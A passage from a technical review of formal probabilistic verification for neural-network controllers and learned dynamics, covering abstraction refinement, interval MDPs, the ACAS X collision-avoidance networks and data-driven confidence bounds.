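|---|---|---|---|
| Decision boundaries only | – | 340,000 | 157 s |
| With transition range | 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s |
| With transition range | 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s |
| With transition range | 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s |
| With transition and action range | 0.005 for both | 12 million | 6,336 s |

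Splitting at decision boundaries alone left the failure bound at 1. The transition rule lowered it to about 0.03 at the lowest threshold. Adding the action rule made little further difference and quadrupled the solving time. By then, the cells along the decision boundaries were already small. A uniform grid of minimum-size cells would have had 236 million cells, about 20 times as many as the largest partition in the table.

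### Scores for systems with continuous noise

Under continuous noise, imprecision in one cell can spread to thousands of cells that lead to it. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) takes this into account. In the systems it studies, the next state is a neural network's prediction plus Gaussian noise, and a strategy chooses among several such networks. Each network can represent a system together with a neural controller.

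For every cell q, they multiply the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success by the total width of the transition intervals leading into q:

score(q) = (p_U(q) − p_L(q)) · Σ (P_U(q′, a, q) − P_L(q′, a, q)),

where the sum runs over all cells q′ and actions a. The score is high if the result for q is uncertain and the model also leaves open how often the system gets there. In each round, they split a fixed number of cells with the highest scores. (The published formula subtracts the upper bound from the lower one in the first factor, which would select the wrong cells. It must be a misprint, since they define the score as positive.)

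The method chooses which dimension to split by applying the network's linear bounds to the cell's edges and finding the edge that stretches the most. For example, if the dynamics double distances along x and halve them along y, it splits the cell along x, because that does more to narrow the range of possible next states.

On a car model with three state variables, the refined partition had about 10,000 cells, roughly a fifth as many as a uniform grid at the finest resolution used. Most of the small cells were in critical places such as obstacle corners. A system with five state variables took about two hours and 15,000 cells. A uniform grid with that many cells would have fewer than seven slices per axis.

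Sun and colleagues use the worst state in a cell to decide where to cut it. Their satisfiability query for a pair of cells returns a state x whose probability of reaching the target is close to the computed maximum. They draw a line from x to the mean of its next state and cut the cell through x, perpendicular to that line. Then they shift the cut so that all the worst states lie on one side, which lowers the transition bound on the other. In their experiment, they applied this rule to only one large cell near the centre of the workspace.

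They prove that when a cell is split, neither part gets a higher failure bound than the original cell, provided the bounds for the following step stay the same. The proof doesn't cover the cells that lead into the split cell, and their bounds can get worse.

In the earlier example, a cell's next state has a mean between 0.4 and 0.8 and noise with standard deviation 0.5. Suppose that landing in [0, 1] means certain failure later and that everything else is safe. The exact interval for the probability of landing in [0, 1] is [0.601, 0.683]. Splitting the target at 0.5 gives intervals of [0.219, 0.367] and [0.306, 0.383] for its two halves, so the adversary can give them a total probability anywhere between 0.525 and 0.750. The bounds are still sound, but they are looser because the highest probabilities for the two halves occur at different means.

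Adams and colleagues state that the error decreases monotonically as the cells get smaller, but this example contradicts that for a single split. The solution is to keep the old interval as a limit on the total probability of the two halves, as in the two-layer IMDPs of the previous section. The method of Katz and colleagues avoids this problem because it assigns each outcome's whole probability to the worst cell the outcome can reach. Splitting that cell can't raise the result as long as neither half has a higher bound than the original cell had.

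### Splitting along a counterexample

Counterexample-guided refinement is a standard technique for programs and other systems without probabilities. If the finite model violates the required property, a model checker returns a run that shows the violation. The refinement algorithm then checks whether the concrete system can produce the same run. If it can, the system is unsafe. If not, the run is spurious, and the algorithm splits a cell to eliminate it.

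In a probabilistic system, a single run is usually not probable enough to exceed the limit, so the counterexample is a set of runs together with the adversary's choices. The running example needs only one run. Suppose the system starts in [1.5, 2) and its probability of failing within two steps must not exceed 0.1. If B is not split, the bound is 0.125, which comes from the run B, C, failure. The run reaches this probability only if R has probability 0.5 in B, but no start in [1.5, 2) gives R a probability above 0.366. Splitting B at 1.5 removes the impossible choice and lowers the bound to 0.092, which is below the limit, so C does not need to be split.

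*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022), which is for systems without randomness, uses counterexamples during training to choose which cells to split. The network receives a cell's boundaries as input instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action throughout the cell. After a round of training, a model checker tests the required properties on the cells. If a property fails, the program splits the cells where the violation occurs and trains the network again.

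Splitting a cell along every dimension would produce 2ⁿ cells, where n is the number of state variables. Jin and colleagues therefore split only the variables that appear in the property. One of their tasks is to drive a car up a hill, and the property is that the car's position eventually reaches 0.45. For a violation in the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, they split the position range at 0.1 and leave the velocity range whole. This creates fewer cells but could miss the real cause of the violation, since velocity also affects whether the car gets up the hill.

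The method doesn't check whether a counterexample is spurious, because the cell containing it doesn't show which initial state it came from. As a result, some rounds of splitting and training are unnecessary. In the paper's tests on six control tasks, every network trained this way satisfied its properties. But because the method changes the network, it can't verify a finished controller without modification.

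### Merging cells that lie inside others

An unfolding can also shrink its model by discarding a new cell that lies inside an old one, as described earlier. The program has to search thousands of old cells quickly to find one that contains the new cell. In their work on faulty actuators, Bacci and Parker store the cells in an R*-tree, which groups nearby boxes inside larger boxes. A search can then skip every group whose outer box doesn't touch the new cell.

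For softmax policies, Bacci and Parker ran the same benchmarks with and without merging:

| Benchmark and shape of cells | Cells, merging | Time, merging | Cells, no merging | Time, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 1,727 | 30 min | 18,890 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 2,489 | 33 min | 13,437 | 111 min |
| Cruise control, boxes | 1,522 | 85 min | 11,334 | 176 min |
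| Cruise control, octagons | 1,415 | 60 min | 7,609 | 152 min |
| Pendulum, boxes | 1,494 | 71 min | 5,436 | 69 min |

The loss of precision varied widely. For the bouncing ball, merging raised the failure bound from 0.006 to 0.63 with boxes but left it at 0 with octagons. The boxes produced large cells that contained most of the later ones and eventually overlapped the unsafe region, so every cell merged into them received a high bound. For the pendulum, merging did not change the bound. Bacci and Parker say that it reduced the running time there, but their measurements show no reduction.

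Merging can still help if the time saved is used for finer splitting. On cruise control with octagons, φ = 0.33 with merging took 60 minutes and gave a bound of 0.078, while φ = 0.5 without merging took 52 minutes and gave 0.12. With the more general template polyhedra, the run without merging did better.

### When does refinement stop?

A minimum cell size guarantees that splitting ends, because a bounded region holds only finitely many cells of that size. MOSAIC and both stages of Katz and colleagues' method have such a minimum. In the worst case they end with a uniform grid of the smallest cells, and the failure bound may still be too high.

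The spread rule for softmax policies sets no absolute minimum size for a piece and guarantees only that each cut removes at least a fixed share of the piece's width in the chosen direction. A softmax policy's probabilities change continuously with the state, so the spread falls below φ once a piece is small enough in every direction. Splitting therefore ends unless the program keeps cutting in some directions and never cuts enough in another that matters. Bacci and Parker don't prove that this can't happen, though it seems unlikely in practice. The rule wouldn't work for a network that picks a single action in each state, because any piece that crosses a decision boundary has a spread of 1, however small it is.

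The scoring rule of Adams and colleagues, the cuts of Sun and colleagues and the training loop of Jin and colleagues have no built-in guarantee of reaching a required precision. The user can stop either of the first two after any round because each round's bounds are sound, but Jin and colleagues' loop has to continue until every property holds.

Even when splitting is certain to terminate, it may produce so many cells that a coarser partition has to be accepted. On the full aircraft model, Katz and colleagues gradually raised the action-range threshold during solving so that the program split fewer cells as it went on.

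## What the method has proved about trained controllers

Only a few studies have applied these finite models to trained controllers. Earlier sections describe techniques from three of them: MOSAIC, which Bacci and Parker built for faulty actuators; their later work on softmax policies; and the aircraft study by Katz and colleagues.

Of these three, only the work on softmax policies builds a true IMDP. Its transition probabilities come from the network and vary within a cell, so they must be represented as intervals. In the other two studies, the network picks a single action in each state, and the randomness comes from actuator faults or accelerations. The user supplies their probabilities, which are the same everywhere in a cell, so an ordinary MDP is enough. Its adversary still makes worst-case choices, but about which action the network takes and which cell the system lands in. The same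 soundness argument applies to both models.

| Controllers | Finite model | Hidden units | Horizon | Largest model | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and cart-pole with faulty actuators | MDP | 192 | 7 steps | 225,000 states | about 50 minutes |
| Bouncing ball, cruise control and pendulum with softmax policies | IMDP | up to 128 | 20, 7 and 6 steps | 19,000 cells | 176 minutes |
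| Aircraft collision avoidance | MDP | 125 in each of nine networks | 40 steps | 12 million cells (simplified version) | about 10 days (full version) |

### Actions that repeat by mistake

For the tests with faulty actuators, Bacci and Parker trained one network to balance a pendulum and another to balance a pole on a cart. They used deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates each action's long-run value and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The faults were present during the 6,000 training episodes, so the networks could learn to allow for them.

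Each action is executed twice with probability 0.2. Over seven steps, the probability that at least one action repeats is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 0.79, so a controller that works only without faults would probably soon fail.

From a single starting state, two outcomes per step lead to at most 255 states in seven steps, which a computer can enumerate immediately. The pendulum model has 160,000 states before refinement because it covers a whole region of starting states. Bacci also tried listing every state to three decimal places, which was feasible for six steps but took more than five hours for longer horizons. Such a list also wouldn't have given a proof, because it leaves out the states between the listed ones.

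The results are maps that give a separate failure bound for each part of the starting region. The bound is zero on part of the pendulum's map. Any pattern of repeated and normal actions over seven steps has a probability of at least 0.2⁷, about 0.000013, so a bound of zero means that no pattern of faults can make the controller fail from those starts. For the pole on a cart, large parts of the starting region have bounds close to zero. Bacci and Parker plot how much of the region's volume falls under each bound, so a user can choose an acceptable failure probability and see how much of the region meets it. They don't give a worst-case figure for either controller.

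Seven steps is a very short time for these systems. The standard cart-pole task advances 0.02 seconds per step, so the horizon covers 0.14 seconds, or 0.28 seconds if every action repeats. A pole that is falling but hasn't passed the failure angle by then counts as safe.

### Boxes, octagons and custom templates

Bacci and Parker compared cell shapes on their softmax policies. Their clearest result comes from the bouncing ball, where the controller decides at each step whether to hit the ball with a piston. The figures given earlier (0.63 for boxes with merging, 0.006 for boxes without it and 0 for octagons) are upper bounds on the probability of failure within 20 steps for the larger of two starting regions. The octagon bound is sound, so the true failure probability is zero, and the two box bounds are above zero only because they are imprecise. A user who tried only boxes with merging would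 have concluded that a safe controller might fail in almost two thirds of runs.

The bound of zero is limited evidence about what the network learned. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, so any sequence of hits and misses can occur. If the bound is exactly zero and not just rounded to zero, no sequence of actions leads to failure within 20 steps, and a controller that chose at random would pass the same test. The physics makes this plausible. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, as in an earlier bouncing-ball study by the same researchers, the horizon is two seconds. A ball that starts 5 to 9 metres up takes between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds to reach the ground unless the piston speeds it up, so the proof covers little more than the first bounce.

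Cruise control is a better test of the policy, because some sequences of actions do end in a crash. The controller follows another car and either accelerates or brakes. With octagons, no merging and the finer splitting threshold, the upper bound on the probability of a crash within seven steps was about 0.03. A controller that samples its actions would find it hard to avoid some risk of this size. If a crash took seven accelerations in a row and the policy accelerated with probability 0.6 each time, the crash probability would be 0.6⁷, or 0.028. Since the method computes no lower bound, it isn't clear how far the true probability is below 0.03.

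Octagons take more computation per cell than boxes. In the runs without merging, running time averaged 0.29 seconds per box and 0.50 seconds per octagon for the bouncing ball, and 0.93 and 1.20 seconds for cruise control. But the octagon runs needed fewer cells, and on cruise control this made their total running time shorter.

On cruise control, custom templates gave worse bounds than octagons, and merging worsened their results more. They should have done better, since the user can choose their directions to suit the problem. In his thesis, Bacci matched the template's slope to the boundary where the car's policy switches from mostly braking to mostly accelerating. Cuts parallel to that boundary separate states with different action probabilities, so fewer cells are needed to represent the policy.

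This is probably because a template determines both where the program can cut a cell and how tightly it can enclose the next states. A direction that follows the policy's boundary is ideal for cutting, but the cars' motion may stretch a cell in another direction, and the enclosure then includes states that cannot occur. Merging makes this worse by replacing small cells with larger ones of the same shape. Octagons are not designed for either purpose, but their directions work reasonably well in many cases.

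The pendulum was the hardest of the three tasks because its motion is strongly non-linear and it has three actions: push left, push right and do nothing. In part of the state space, the trained policy gives all three nearly equal probability. A controller that samples from the policy behaves almost randomly there, and the finite model has to include every action from every cell. Bacci limited each pendulum experiment to three hours.

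### Forty seconds of flight

The study by Katz and colleagues has the longest horizon of the three and the result closest to a real application. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, looks up its advice in a large numerical table. Earlier work had shown that neural networks could reproduce such a table in about a thousandth of the storage. Katz and colleagues verified such networks from an open-source project loosely modeled on the vertical part of ACAS X.

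The networks choose among nine advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a command to climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute or more. There is one network for each possible previous advisory. Each network's four inputs are the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time left until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The run fails if the two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when that time runs out.

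Earlier analyses of such networks determined only whether a collision was possible, not how likely it was. They could rule out collisions only under strong assumptions about how the aircraft move. If the other aircraft can accelerate freely, there is usually some sequence of accelerations, however unlikely, that ends in a collision. In the model of Katz and colleagues, the other aircraft has three equally likely accelerations each second, so any one 40-second sequence has a probability of 3⁻⁴⁰, less than one in ten billion billion. A yes-or-no analysis would treat a controller that fails only on one such sequence the same as one that always fails.

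For each advisory there are at most nine outcomes per step, because the aircraft under control also has three possible accelerations. These outcomes play the same role as the noise pieces in a set-valued MDP. The program assigns the whole probability pᵢ of outcome i to the most dangerous cell that the outcome can reach from cell c, and then takes the worst advisory:

V(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · max V(c′),

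where a runs over the advisories the network could give in c, and c′ over the cells that outcome i can reach.

Suppose there are three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first can lead to cells with bounds of 0.01 and 0.04, the second only to a cell with bound 0.02, and the third to cells with bounds of 0.04 and 0.10. The rule gives

0.5 · 0.04 + 0.3 · 0.02 + 0.2 · 0.10 = 0.046.

If every outcome led to its safest cell instead, the value would be 0.019. The bound of 0.046 may be too high, because there may be no single point in the cell from which the first and third outcomes both lead to their worst cells.

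On the simplified model, where the other aircraft descends at a fixed 90 feet per second, the final bound was 0.0268. On the full model, the bounds for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation were:

| Vertical speeds at the start | Bound on the probability of a near collision |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft in level flight | 0.0473 |
| Controlled aircraft climbing at 60 ft/s, the other level | 0.0462 |
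| Both climbing at 60 ft/s | 0.0437 |
| Any speeds in the model | 0.0605 |

In the cell with the highest bound, both aircraft are descending. The controlled aircraft descends at 99 to 100 feet per second, the limit of the modelled range. The other aircraft is about 660 feet below it and descends at about 78 feet per second. If neither changed speed, the controlled aircraft would descend past the other and end up roughly 200 feet below it.

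The 6% bound applies only to encounters that bring the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally, not to every flight. The time to loss of separation always counts down to zero in the model, so the aircraft can't avoid each other by turning. The assumed response to the advisories is also pessimistic. The aircraft reacts a second late, and under any advisory other than "clear of conflict" it accelerates the wrong way a fifth of the time. It is unknown how much of the 6% comes from the networks and how much from these assumptions. Katz and colleagues planned to test other response models.

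The bounds were compared with the simulations mentioned at the start and with estimates from ordinary model checking of the table that the networks imitate, using interpolation between entries. As the time to the potential collision increased, the highest probability fell steeply in all three calculations, and the networks' bound stayed close to both estimates without dropping below either.

The bounds are close to the simulation results, which is good evidence that they aren't far too high. But if the true probability is 0.047, an estimate from 1,000 runs can easily be off by 0.013 in either direction, so the simulations can't show whether a bound is one percentage point too high. The networks' bounds were also slightly higher than the table's estimates. This could be because the bounds are imprecise, because replacing the table made the system less safe, or both.

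Early in the project, the analysis also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the networks' policy. Katz and colleagues think they might otherwise have missed the error.

### Training a policy that is easy to verify

The studies so far take the trained network as given. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues change the training instead. They divide the continuous state space into finitely many "decision units" and train a softmax policy on these units instead of exact states, much as Jin and colleagues did for systems without randomness.

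The policy's action probabilities are then constant on each unit, so the program finds them by evaluating the network once per unit. It doesn't need linear relaxations, mixed-integer programming or bounds on logits, and the network's size and architecture hardly matter. Since the probabilities are exact, the finite model is an ordinary MDP. Its adversary only chooses where the system is within a cell that covers several units. The units can also serve as reusable cells, which makes the model grow more slowly than a plain unfolding.

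Yang and colleagues report tighter upper bounds than the previous state-of-the-art method over longer horizons, with less computation. The efficiency gain is easy to believe because the method removes the slowest part of building an IMDP. The bounds are harder to compare because training on decision units produces a different policy from training on exact states. The new policy's bound may be lower because the policy is safer, because the model is more precise, or both. Comparing each bound with simulations of the same policy would separate the two effects.

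A bound on such a policy may not hold for the original network, as the running example shows. Suppose we train a new policy with cells B and C as decision units, and it chooses R with the original network's probabilities at the cell midpoints, 0.366 everywhere in B and 0.161 everywhere in C. R still moves B exactly onto C, so the new policy's two-step failure probability is 0.366 × 0.161, about 0.059, from every start in B. This bound is exact and requires no network verification. But the original network fails with probability 0.125 from x = 1, more than twice as much, so 0.059 is not a sound bound for the original network.

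Abstract training therefore suits a developer who is free to choose the controller, provided the deployed system also converts each state to its decision unit before passing it to the network. If an engineer removed that step to get smoother control, the proof would no longer apply.

The same conversion can be added to a network after training by feeding it the midpoint of the current cell instead of the exact state. The resulting controller is as easy to verify as one trained with the conversion, but it may perform worse because the network was not trained on the coarser input.

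A policy that is constant on each unit is equivalent to a lookup table with one row of action probabilities per unit. The network makes the table trainable and stores it compactly. Larger units mean fewer rows but a cruder controller, since it must treat a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right alike if both fall in the same unit. The action probabilities also change abruptly where two units meet, so a small sensor error near a border can alter the controller's behaviour.

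### Proving that a controller is unsafe

An upper bound on the probability of failure can show that a controller is safe enough, but not that it is dangerous. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, also compute lower bounds, and place no limit on the number of steps. Their systems have bounded integer variables, so the state space is finite but far too large to list. In one task, the network stacks blocks that sometimes fall, and the run fails if too many blocks end up on the table.

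Predicates, which are linear conditions such as x + y ≤ 1, define the cells. States that satisfy the same predicates form one cell, and refinement adds new predicates. The finite model is an MDP with exact probabilities, and its highest failure probability is a sound upper bound on the real system's worst-case failure probability. For the lower bound, the program takes the most probable paths to failure in the finite model and looks for a starting state from which the real system, controlled by the network, can follow them. If it finds one, the total probability of these paths is a sound lower bound.

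The program has to check the failure paths together, by looking for a single start that allows all of them. Suppose a starting cell has one failure path with probability 0.3, possible only from the left half of the cell, and another with probability 0.2, possible only from the right half. The finite model adds these to get 0.5, although no start fails through these paths with a probability above 0.3. If the program can't find a start that allows all the paths, it adds a predicate that separates the starts.

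Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and policy, using policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the program brought the upper and lower bounds on the worst-case failure probability to within 0.05 of each other in 16 cases. In ten of these, it proved that the probability was at least 0.95. A method that computes only an upper bound would have returned a number close to 1 for these ten policies, and the user wouldn't have known whether the controller was unsafe or the bound was loose.

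In the other six cases, both the lower and upper bounds were informative. For one policy that stacks four blocks, the failure probability lies between 0.17 and 0.19. Computing these bounds took about two hours for this policy, which has 64 units per layer, compared with 33 seconds for a similar policy with 32 units per layer and 18 seconds for one with 16. The method found no upper bound below 1 for any of the four policies for a task in which a truck may drop packages.

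General-purpose probabilistic model checkers did much worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into the input languages of five such tools. Four of them solved none of the 32 cases, and the fifth solved one, in 180 seconds, while the specialised program took less than 80.

### Three common limits

Vinzent and colleagues describe research on verifying neural policies under uncertainty as scarce, and the systems verified so far are small. None has more than four continuous inputs, and one of the aircraft system's four inputs is a countdown. The networks have at most a few hundred hidden units. Every result for non-integer systems has a horizon of 40 steps or fewer, apart from the longer horizons claimed for abstract training, which are not quantified.

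Network size is probably the easiest limit to raise. Except for the work on integer systems, these studies bounded their networks with tools from 2021 or earlier, and verifiers can now handle much larger networks on single queries. The number of cells is a more serious obstacle. The softmax runs without merging took between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds per cell. At one second per cell, the 12 million cells of the simplified aircraft model would take 139 days on the same machine. The aircraft study could handle that many because its verifier only had to find which advisories were possible in each cell, and large cells with a single advisory needed only one call.

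Guarantees over short horizons can sometimes be combined into guarantees over longer ones. Suppose that, from every state in some region, the system has probability at least 1 − p of avoiding failure for seven steps and ending back in the region. After n of these seven-step blocks, the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Proving the return to the region is harder than proving that nothing fails within seven steps, and p has to be tiny for the bound to be useful over many blocks. With p = 0.01, the bound reaches 0.63 after 100 blocks, which is 14 seconds for the pole on a cart if each action lasts one time step.

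The methods are also hard to rank, because the studies use different controllers, horizons and sources of randomness. Two of them use the pendulum, but with different networks and kinds of uncertainty. A shared set of trained policies, with simulated failure rates for each, would allow direct comparison, as the annual contest does for network verifiers.

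## When the dynamics or the noise are learned from data

Every bound in the previous section relies on a known model, such as the equations of a pendulum. For many systems, we have only recordings or a simulator whose code is too complicated to analyse. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles on this problem and distinguishes two approaches. Indirect methods fit a model to the data and then verify the model, while direct methods compute guarantees from the data without fitting a model.

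### A neural network as the system

Adams and colleagues, whose refinement rule appeared earlier, study systems that consist of one trained network per action plus Gaussian noise with a known covariance. The roles are therefore reversed compared with the studies of trained controllers: the network is the system, and the method designs the controller. It does so in five steps:

1. Rotate and rescale the coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction and has variance 1. The cells are boxes in these new coordinates.
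2. For each cell and action, find linear functions that bound the network's outputs from below and above. This is the convex relaxation.
3. Evaluate these functions at the corners of the cell. Each corner gives a small box, and the convex hull of the boxes contains every mean the next state can have.
4. Find the lowest and highest probability of landing in each target cell as the mean varies over the hull. The logarithm of this probability is a concave function of the mean, so a standard optimiser finds the maximum, and the minimum lies at a corner of the hull. A faster version encloses the hull in a box and applies the midpoint rule.
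5. Solve the resulting IMDP for the strategy with the highest guaranteed probability of completing the task. The controller then applies the strategy's action for whichever cell the system is in.

| State variables | Actions | Hidden layers | Task | Final cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 with 20 units each | Visit two regions, avoid obstacles | 1,500 | 65 s |
| 3 (a car) | 7 | 4 with 50 units each | Pass an obstacle, reach a region | 10,000 | 36 min |
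| 5 | 3 | 5 with 100 units each | Reach a region, avoid obstacles | 15,000 | 2 h |

The largest networks Adams and colleagues tested have 100 neurons per layer, or 500 in total, although their abstract mentions hundreds per layer. They present the success probabilities as maps. For the car, they mark a cell as solved if the guaranteed probability is at least 0.95, as hopeless under the computed strategy if the upper bound is below 0.95, and as undecided otherwise. Refinement settled many of the undecided cells. With five variables, the strategy succeeds either almost always or almost never from a large part of the state space.

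If there is only one network and it already includes a neural controller, only one strategy is possible, and the same calculation verifies that controller.

In either case the guarantee covers the networks and the assumed noise, but not the difference between the networks' predictions and reality. In the earlier example, the cell's next state has a mean between 0.4 and 0.8 and noise with standard deviation 0.5. If those means are a network's predictions, the highest probability of landing below 0 is 0.212, but it rises to 0.274 if the real mean can be 0.1 lower than predicted.

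Treating the error as a bounded disturbance, as before, requires an error bound that holds at every state in the cell, but a test set gives only the errors at the tested states. Samari and colleagues say that this mismatch is difficult to quantify and that current identification methods for non-linear systems have notable limitations.

### From a count to a transition interval

Direct methods estimate the transition intervals from observed steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and do not require observations of the noise.

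The cell above came from a system on [0, 1) whose next state has mean 0.4 + 0.4x. Suppose we don't know this formula or the noise distribution, only that two starting states at distance d, hit by the same noise, are at most 0.4d apart after one step, so the Lipschitz constant is 0.4. We run the system for one step from the midpoint, x = 0.5, and repeat this 1,000 times.

Every other start in the cell is at most 0.5 away and, with the same noise, would have landed within 0.2 of the observed next state. We therefore widen each observation by 0.2 on both sides and count the widened intervals that lie entirely inside the target [0, 1] and those that touch it. For this system the typical counts are 444 and 830. Every start in the cell would have landed in the target in the 444 cases, and none would have in the 170 cases where the interval misses the target.

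The Clopper–Pearson method turns these counts into a transition interval, given the probability of error β′ that we accept for it. The lower end is the transition probability at which 444 or more successes in 1,000 trials would occur with probability β′/2. The upper end is the transition probability at which 830 or fewer would occur with probability β′/2. With β′ = 0.05, the interval is [0.413, 0.853].

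| What is known | Interval for landing in [0, 1] |
|---|---|
| Exact model | [0.601, 0.683] |
| Unlimited samples | [0.444, 0.830] |
| 1,000 samples, 95% confidence for this interval alone | [0.413, 0.853] |
| 1,000 samples, 95% confidence for 10,000 intervals jointly | [0.373, 0.880] |
| 100,000 samples, 95% confidence for 10,000 intervals jointly | [0.437, 0.835] |

Most of the width comes from the size of the cell, which more samples can't reduce. Halving the cell would halve the widening it causes, from 0.2 to 0.1.

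### Sharing the confidence

The soundness proof holds only if every interval in the model is correct. If each of 10,000 intervals had a 5% chance of being wrong, some of them almost certainly would be. The usual remedy is the union bound, under which the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, whether or not the errors are related. To keep the total error probability at or below β, each of the n intervals is allowed an error probability of β′ = β/n. With β = 0.05 and n = 10,000, β′ is 0.000005.

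Such strictness takes fewer extra samples than one might expect. Nazeri and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that

N ≥ ln(1/β̄) / (2ε²)

samples are enough for a margin of ε, where β̄ is the error probability allowed for one end of an interval. Lowering β̄ from 0.025 to 0.0000025 multiplies the required number by only 3.5, because β̄ enters through its logarithm.

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* applies this scheme to a car that has to park, using 200 million samples and 144 cells. The model has 8,199 transitions, so the paper divides an error probability of 0.05 by 10,000 and claims 95% confidence for the whole model.

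That divisor looks too small. The program divides each cell into nine parts, estimates intervals for 121 possible inputs in each part, and keeps the input that looks best on the same data. Picking the best of many estimates favours those that happen to be too optimistic, so the divisor has to count the intervals for the rejected inputs too, about 23 million in all. The flaw is easy to fix, since covering all of them with the same margin would take only about 1.6 times as many samples.

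### Confidence is not the failure probability

If all the intervals are correct, the adversary can copy the true behaviour and the soundness proof goes through as before. The result is a claim with two layers: with confidence 1 − β over the data, the failure probability is at most p. Written out in full, if V(q) is the bound computed from the data for cell q, then

Pr[ Fail(k, x) ≤ V(q) for every cell q and every state x in q ] ≥ 1 − β.

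The outer probability, Pr, is over the draw of the data set, and the inner one, Fail(k, x), is over later runs of the system. Suppose p = 0.05 and β = 0.001. Among many data sets collected in the same way, at most about one in a thousand would lead to a wrong bound. The failure probability is at most one in twenty when the bound is right, but could be anything up to 1 when it is wrong.

The claim covers one data set. If someone collects 20 independent data sets with β = 0.05 each and reports only the lowest bound, the chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is wrong can be as high as 64%. Choosing the best strategy from a single learned model does not cause this problem, because if the intervals are correct, the bounds hold for all strategies at once.

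### How tight are the learned bounds?

A transition that never occurs in the sample still gets a positive upper probability, because it may be rare. The adversary can use all these small probabilities together. The car-parking model apparently drops unobserved transitions, since its 827 state–action pairs, each with 145 possible next states, would otherwise give about 120,000 transitions.

Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) deal with this in their tool *DARSY* by drawing two independent batches of samples. They use the first to select the cells that the system is likely to reach, and the second to compute probability intervals for those cells, plus one interval for landing anywhere else, which counts as failure. The tool can also build two-layer IMDPs, which help here because they place a single small upper bound on the probability of reaching a block of rarely reached cells.

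They tested the tool on 13 control tasks, using a confidence level of 99.9%. The table gives the guaranteed probability of success for three of them, by number of samples per cell and action. The last column gives the success rate in 1,000 simulations of the strategy learned from the most samples.

| Task | Model | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | IMDP | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
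| Room temperature | Two-layer | 0.246 | 0.696 | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Car on a hill | IMDP | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Car on a hill | Two-layer | 0.059 | 0.772 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | IMDP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | Two-layer | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 1.000 |

With bounded noise, the pendulum's IMDP guarantee reached 0.992. Gaussian noise spreads further, so each cell and action has about 200 possible next cells instead of about 43. With 1,000 samples, a next cell that never appears in the samples still has an upper probability bound of about 0.024. Over 200 cells, the upper bounds add up to far more than 1, so the adversary has a lot of freedom to shift probability toward bad outcomes.

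The largest pendulum runs used about 12 billion simulated steps. At a tenth of a second per step, collecting that many from a real pendulum would take about 38 years. Badings and colleagues therefore require a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, although they note that their technique also works on a fixed set of suitable measurements. With a simulator, the guarantee again applies only to a model and doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the real system.

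### What the methods assume

The methods differ mainly in what the user must know beforehand. Bahmani and colleagues describe an older approach for systems with known linear dynamics, in which only the distribution of the additive noise is learned from data. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* and DARSY allow unknown non-linear dynamics and any noise distribution, but require a Lipschitz constant. The factored models of Nazeri and colleagues also require the noise to be independent across state variables.

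All of them need independent noise samples. The proof by Nazeri and colleagues, as written, doesn't cover samples taken from consecutive steps of one long run, because the noise in one step affects where the next step starts.

The assumed Lipschitz constant is the most likely source of error. It can come from expert knowledge or from worst-case reasoning about a partly known model, and estimating it from observations requires further smoothness assumptions. The confidence 1 − β doesn't account for the chance that the constant is wrong. If we had assumed a constant of 0 in the example, we would not have widened the observations, and 100,000 samples would have given an interval of about [0.666, 0.680]. This interval excludes 0.601, the true probability of landing in the target from starts near the right end of the cell. More samples from the midpoint would narrow the interval without correcting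 this error.

Learned intervals also affect which temporal-logic tasks one can verify. An unobserved transition has a lower probability bound of 0 and a positive upper bound, which makes the model unstable, although Bahmani and colleagues suggest that models learned from data are naturally stable because every observed transition has positive probability. If the adversary can give the system a small chance of leaving the grid at every step, the system will eventually leave, so the guaranteed probability of completing any task that requires it to stay inside forever is 0.

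### Learned dynamics with a fixed neural policy

The experiments with these direct methods all design a strategy. One can also verify a fixed neural policy by sampling the closed loop, but this requires a Lipschitz constant that holds for the closed loop. If the next state changes by at most L_X per unit of state and L_U per unit of command, and the network's output changes by at most K per unit of state, then the closed loop's Lipschitz constant is at most L_X + L_U·K.

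This can be very pessimistic. In the worked example, the system adds the command 0.4 − 0.6x to the state, so L_X and L_U are both 1 and K is 0.6. The formula gives 1.6 instead of the true 0.4 because it doesn't account for the controller's correction counteracting the deviation. The observations would have to be widened by 0.8 instead of 0.2, and even unlimited data would only narrow the probability of landing in [0, 1] to the interval [0, 0.989]. Cells a quarter as wide would bring the widening back to 0.2.

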